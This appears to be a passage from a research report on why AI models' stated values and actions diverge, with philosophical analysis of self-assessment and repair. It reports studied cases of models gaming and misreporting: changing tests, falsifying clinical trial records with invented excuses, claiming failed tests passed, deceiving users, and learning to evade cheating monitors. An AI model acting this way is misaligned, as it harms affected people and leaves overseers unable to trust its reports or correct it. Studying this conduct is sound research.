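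The behaviour has continued in newer models. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Neither finding by itself shows whether the models recognised what they were doing.

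Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) provide a closer counterpart to the question put to o3 in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which now covers models from 2026. They gave twelve models 40 simulated jobs in which a performance target conflicted with rules the model was supposed to follow. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Minimax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would qualify too. A panel of four models judged how often each model had broken the rules on purpose, but no human checked the verdicts. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20.

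Li and colleagues then asked each model, in a separate session, to judge its own runs. The eleven models that had broken the rules called between 61 and 96 per cent of their violations unethical. This measure covers only runs in which the model broke the rules, so a model that called every run unethical would score 100 per cent. The figures are therefore easier to trust for the models that also served on the panel, since any two of the four panel members agreed at least 86.5 per cent of the time about whether a run was a violation.

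### What a later answer leaves open

A later answer shows what a model can recognise when someone asks it to look. The question to o3 drew attention to its plan and mentioned the user's intention, which o3 may not have considered while planning. Li and colleagues gave models a finished run and asked them to judge it. Similarly, a chess player who watches a recording of his game may see that a move lost his queen, though he didn't see it when he made the move. A model may also have learned in training to condemn cheating whenever someone asks about it, regardless of what it recognised while cheating.

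In the clinical trial, Minimax-M2.7 wrote while overwriting the results that it was correcting "data quality issues" and that the high values might be data entry errors, though it had no evidence of any error. If it later called the run unethical, as it did with 68 per cent of its violations, that would not prove it had thought so at the time. Socrates might say that it misjudged what it was doing, while a less charitable observer might say that it made up an excuse.

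A model's written reasoning before it acts is better evidence of whether it understood a rule than how often it breaks the rule. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests in which some models acknowledged a game's rules in their reasoning, dismissed the legitimate moves, and then broke the rules. The paper also reports that a model that hacks once almost always hacks again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a model that has misunderstood a rule will also break it repeatedly.

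Concealment is also evidence, because an agent that hides what it did has probably classified it as something to hide. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what it was supposed to do and acted deceptively.

### Varying the incentive

Testers can check whether the warehouse agent knows that it is falsifying records by changing what it stands to gain. They could leave the late dates alone but lower the target until honest records would meet it. An agent that changed the dates only to reach the target should then stop. If it keeps changing them, it has probably misunderstood the records.

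Li and colleagues varied the pressure by writing two versions of each job. One version required a result, such as statistical significance. The other stated only that passing a check would improve the chances of publication. Of 473 pairs of runs, the models broke the rules under both versions in 109 pairs, under neither in 284, only under the requirement in 50, and only under the milder wording in 30. Obedience to a demand therefore cannot explain all the violations. But both versions included a target, so the comparison does not show what the models would have done without one.

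Other details of the situation can have an even larger effect. Models manipulated their data in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in 4.5 per cent when doing much the same work for a grant application. They may not have recognised that the rule against manipulating data applied to the article, or they may have recognised it and given it less weight. Asking the models to classify the manipulation before they carried it out would help distinguish these explanations.

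### Intervening on internal states

A model's statements may also have little to do with what drives its actions. Agolli summarises several experiments on whether models can report their own internal states. Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models what they noticed. Under the best conditions, the most capable models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only on simple tasks. Jiawei Wang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions about when to decline a question, even when wrong answers were heavily penalised.

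None of these experiments concerned values, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model's statements about its values come from introspection. A more direct check is to change an internal state and see whether the model's statements, its actions, or both change.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used this method to study cheating. They suspected that models, like people, cheat more when a task is going badly. They had models write stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, was going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They took the difference between a model's average internal activity for the two kinds of story and called the resulting pattern task badness, which they could add or subtract while the model worked.

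Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass, and told it not to change the tests. It cheated in 97 per cent of runs. When they subtracted a moderate amount of the task badness pattern, it cheated in 39 per cent, whereas subtracting a random pattern had no effect. Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest solutions for longer. This suggests that the intervention did not work by changing how well Qwen understood its situation. However, Qwen could recognise that the tests were impossible without judging that it would be wrong to change them.

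Subtracting twice as much eliminated the cheating because Qwen no longer detected that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. A test that only counted cheating would still have given it a perfect score.

The results for other models were less clear. Steering Gemma against task badness reduced its cheating on an impossible programming task, but not on a task whose instructions left unclear whether it was allowed to open a competitor's file. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues infer that task badness drives cheating only when a model recognises it as cheating. This is plausible but relies heavily on one ambiguous task. The steering changes that affected cheating were also about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before Qwen cheated, so task badness probably explains only part of Qwen's ordinary cheating.

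Training can also improve a score without correcting the fault. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring software and then fixing them. This would remove those opportunities to cheat, but would not by itself make the model less likely to exploit another flaw.

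### When the self-assessment is the worse judge

A developer might try to correct gaps by building an agent that always follows its own judgement about whether it has gone wrong. Agolli uses conflicts between beliefs to argue that this can make an agent worse. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its present evidence does not justify that belief. The tired nurse would be epistemically akratic if she went on trusting her sum.

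In the main example, an AI agent reasons soundly and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit part of a software library. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but does not identify a mistake. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion.

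A developer could make the agent drop every conclusion that fails its self-assessment. Agolli develops the best defence of this rule from the work of the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. If most warnings from the self-assessment are accurate, and the agent cannot tell which ones are misleading, it will do better by always heeding them. But an artificial agent might be able to tell them apart using information that its self-assessment cannot use.

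Suppose an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, 100 of them through sound reasoning, and has received a warning about each. It gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one, and scores nothing for dropping either kind. An internal signal, perhaps a level of confidence, is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
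|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer to the warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Never defer | 100 | 900 | −800 |

The self-assessment has no access to the signal but does have other information, such as the result of a quick, fallible check. It approves 60 conclusions, of which 40 are sound, and rejects 940, of which 880 are unsound, so it is right 920 times out of 1,000.

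A veto, however, would make a difference only where the agent would keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. In 57 of these 101 cases the conclusion is sound, so a veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. These cases are unusual because the signal has already marked them as likely to be sound. The figure of 920 is also less impressive than it looks, since rejecting every conclusion would be right 900 times.

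The result depends on a very good signal. In the example, the signal is 19 times as likely to be present when the reasoning is sound as when it isn't, and Agolli calculates that this ratio must exceed 9 for using the signal to be better than always deferring. If the signal were present in 80 per cent of the sound cases and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, the agent would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 unsound ones and score −100, so it would do better to defer.

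Even when the agent should not obey its self-assessment, it should use it to decide which conclusions to have checked. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it rejected in self-assessment are unsound, compared with one of the 39 it approved. If a check that catches every unsound conclusion deducts 0.2 points, it is worth checking the rejected conclusions before reporting them, but not the approved ones. The agent does best to keep believing a rejected conclusion while having someone check it.

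### Why rewarding agreement can do harm

Instead of using a veto, developers could reward the agent whenever its conclusions agree with its self-assessment. The agent could then get the reward by dropping every conclusion the self-assessment rejects, which would lose a correct finding in the library example. It could also get the reward by learning to approve whatever it keeps.

Another of Agolli's agents, which audits invoices, concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Teaching the self-assessment to approve the conclusion would damage the part of the agent that was working.

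Counting the conflicts doesn't show which repair an agent needs. Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each with 100 sound ones. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion but the agent keeps 140, so there are 140 conflicts. In one group, 95 of those 140 are sound, and a veto reduces the score from +50 to 0. In the other, only 45 are sound, and a veto raises the score from −50 to 0. More frequent conflict can also be a sign of progress if a self-assessment has started to detect mistakes it used to miss.

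Some experiments show related damage, though none rewarded this sort of agreement directly. Agolli cites a study by Jie Huang and colleagues in which models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback and replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than they fixed wrong ones. In a study by David Africa and Hans Ting, models whose own grades determined their rewards gave themselves higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

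Agolli does not claim that any current system works like the agent with the signal. Such a system would need a signal that tracks whether its reasoning was sound and guides which conclusions it keeps even after a credible warning. It would also have to assess itself without access to that signal or to evidence of how reliable its decisions to keep conclusions have been.

Researchers have found something like some of these conditions. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself and 0.5 for chance. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would change its answer after receiving contrary advice. But these studies concern whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer can come from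 bad reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that all the conditions hold at once in one system.

### From belief to action

The difficulty of repair applies equally to a gap between values and actions. Like the wide-scope enkratic requirement, a reward for agreement between them doesn't specify which should change, so a model that cheats could earn the reward by saying that cheating is fine.

Sometimes the statement needs correcting, rather than the action. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant says it would never disclose a patient's records without consent, then tells an ambulance crew that an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin. Like Huckleberry Finn, the assistant has acted better than its principle, and its developers should amend the principle. By contrast, o3 was correct when it denied that its plan matched the user's intention, so the plan needed to change.

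The case for overriding a negative self-assessment is weaker for actions than for beliefs. In the example of the 1,000 conclusions, a mistake loses as many points as a success gains, but a harmful action can do far more harm than a useful one does good. If each unsound conclusion the agent kept lost three points instead of one, following the signal would score 95 − 135 = −40, and always deferring would be better. Agolli accepts that a negative self-assessment can have more authority over actions than over beliefs. An agent might reasonably keep believing that a piece of software is unsafe, but wait for someone to check before shutting it down.

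It is also harder to establish that an agent's actions are more trustworthy than its stated values. Investigators can check a conclusion about software against the source code, and they can check whether the warehouse agent falsified a date. But if an agent ranks kindness above honesty in its choices and honesty above kindness in its statements, no record shows which ranking is better. The developers would have to decide which ranking they could defend, perhaps case by case.

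### When one system holds both attitudes

For convenience, this report has so far described AI agents as believing and judging things. A model may output that a piece of software is vulnerable and then, given another prompt, output that its analysis does not justify that claim. As Agolli points out, two such answers are not enough to make the model akratic.

On Agolli's account, what matters is how each state affects what the agent goes on to do. If the agent believes the software is vulnerable, it should reason from that belief and act on it, not only explore what would follow if it were true. If it also judges that the belief is unjustified, that judgement should affect how it reports the conclusion, whether it asks for verification, and what it says when asked whether the conclusion is established.

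Agolli also proposes a double dissociation, a test neuropsychologists have long used to show that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Researchers would first change the agent's internal signal while keeping the evaluator's warning and record the same. The agent should then change which conclusions it keeps, but not its self-assessment. Next, they would leave the signal strong and change the evaluator's record, which should change the agent's self-assessment but not which conclusions it keeps. Both results together would suggest that the agent has two attitudes with separate grounds, rather than one attitude that it expresses inconsistently.

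Testers could adapt this to the warehouse agent. They could vary how far the honest records fall short of the target and see whether the agent changes more dates as the shortfall grows, while still classifying the changes as falsification. Then, with the target still far out of reach, they could vary the evidence that the late dates are typing errors. The agent's classification should follow the evidence, but it should keep changing the dates either way. The Qwen experiment resembles only the first half of this test, because the intervention changed how often Qwen cheated but not whether it saw that the tests were impossible. The experiment did not establish whether Qwen judged cheating to be wrong, or whether that judgement could change while the cheating stayed the same.

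Double dissociation alone would not show akrasia. If a company used one program to keep its records and another to comment on them, the two could vary independently without either being akratic. The states must also play the right roles in one agent's activity. Even if they don't, Agolli's warning about repairs still applies, because forcing two processes to agree can damage the better one whether or not either is a belief.

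### Values that could matter morally

A gap does not show whether a system has values. The traveller cares about seeing her father even though she cancels her flight, and if people lost a value whenever they acted against it, few would count as having any. But noise or a learned phrase could produce the same mismatch in a system without values. Passing a consistency test does not show that a system has values either. A simple program that prints "I value accuracy" and rejects every incorrect date would pass a test on record-keeping without valuing anything.

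Better evidence would be a state that guides a system's choices in unfamiliar situations, and still does when acting on it means giving something up. Claude Opus 4 provided a little evidence of this kind when it paid to read letters on the topics it had named. On Schwitzgebel's account, a system with only some of the relevant dispositions might be somewhere between having the value and lacking it.

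Even if a system has a value in the sense that a stable state guides what it says and does, frustrating that value might not harm it. Harm requires that things can go well or badly for the system, and on many views this requires it to feel something. Part of the task-badness pattern in Qwen resembles the patterns for being desperate, overwhelmed and ashamed, although Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had told the models not to use emotional words in their stories. Steering shows that the pattern also affects what Qwen does, but not whether Qwen feels anything. A model could represent distress and use that representation without being distressed, much as a novelist can work out what a desperate character would do next without feeling desperate.
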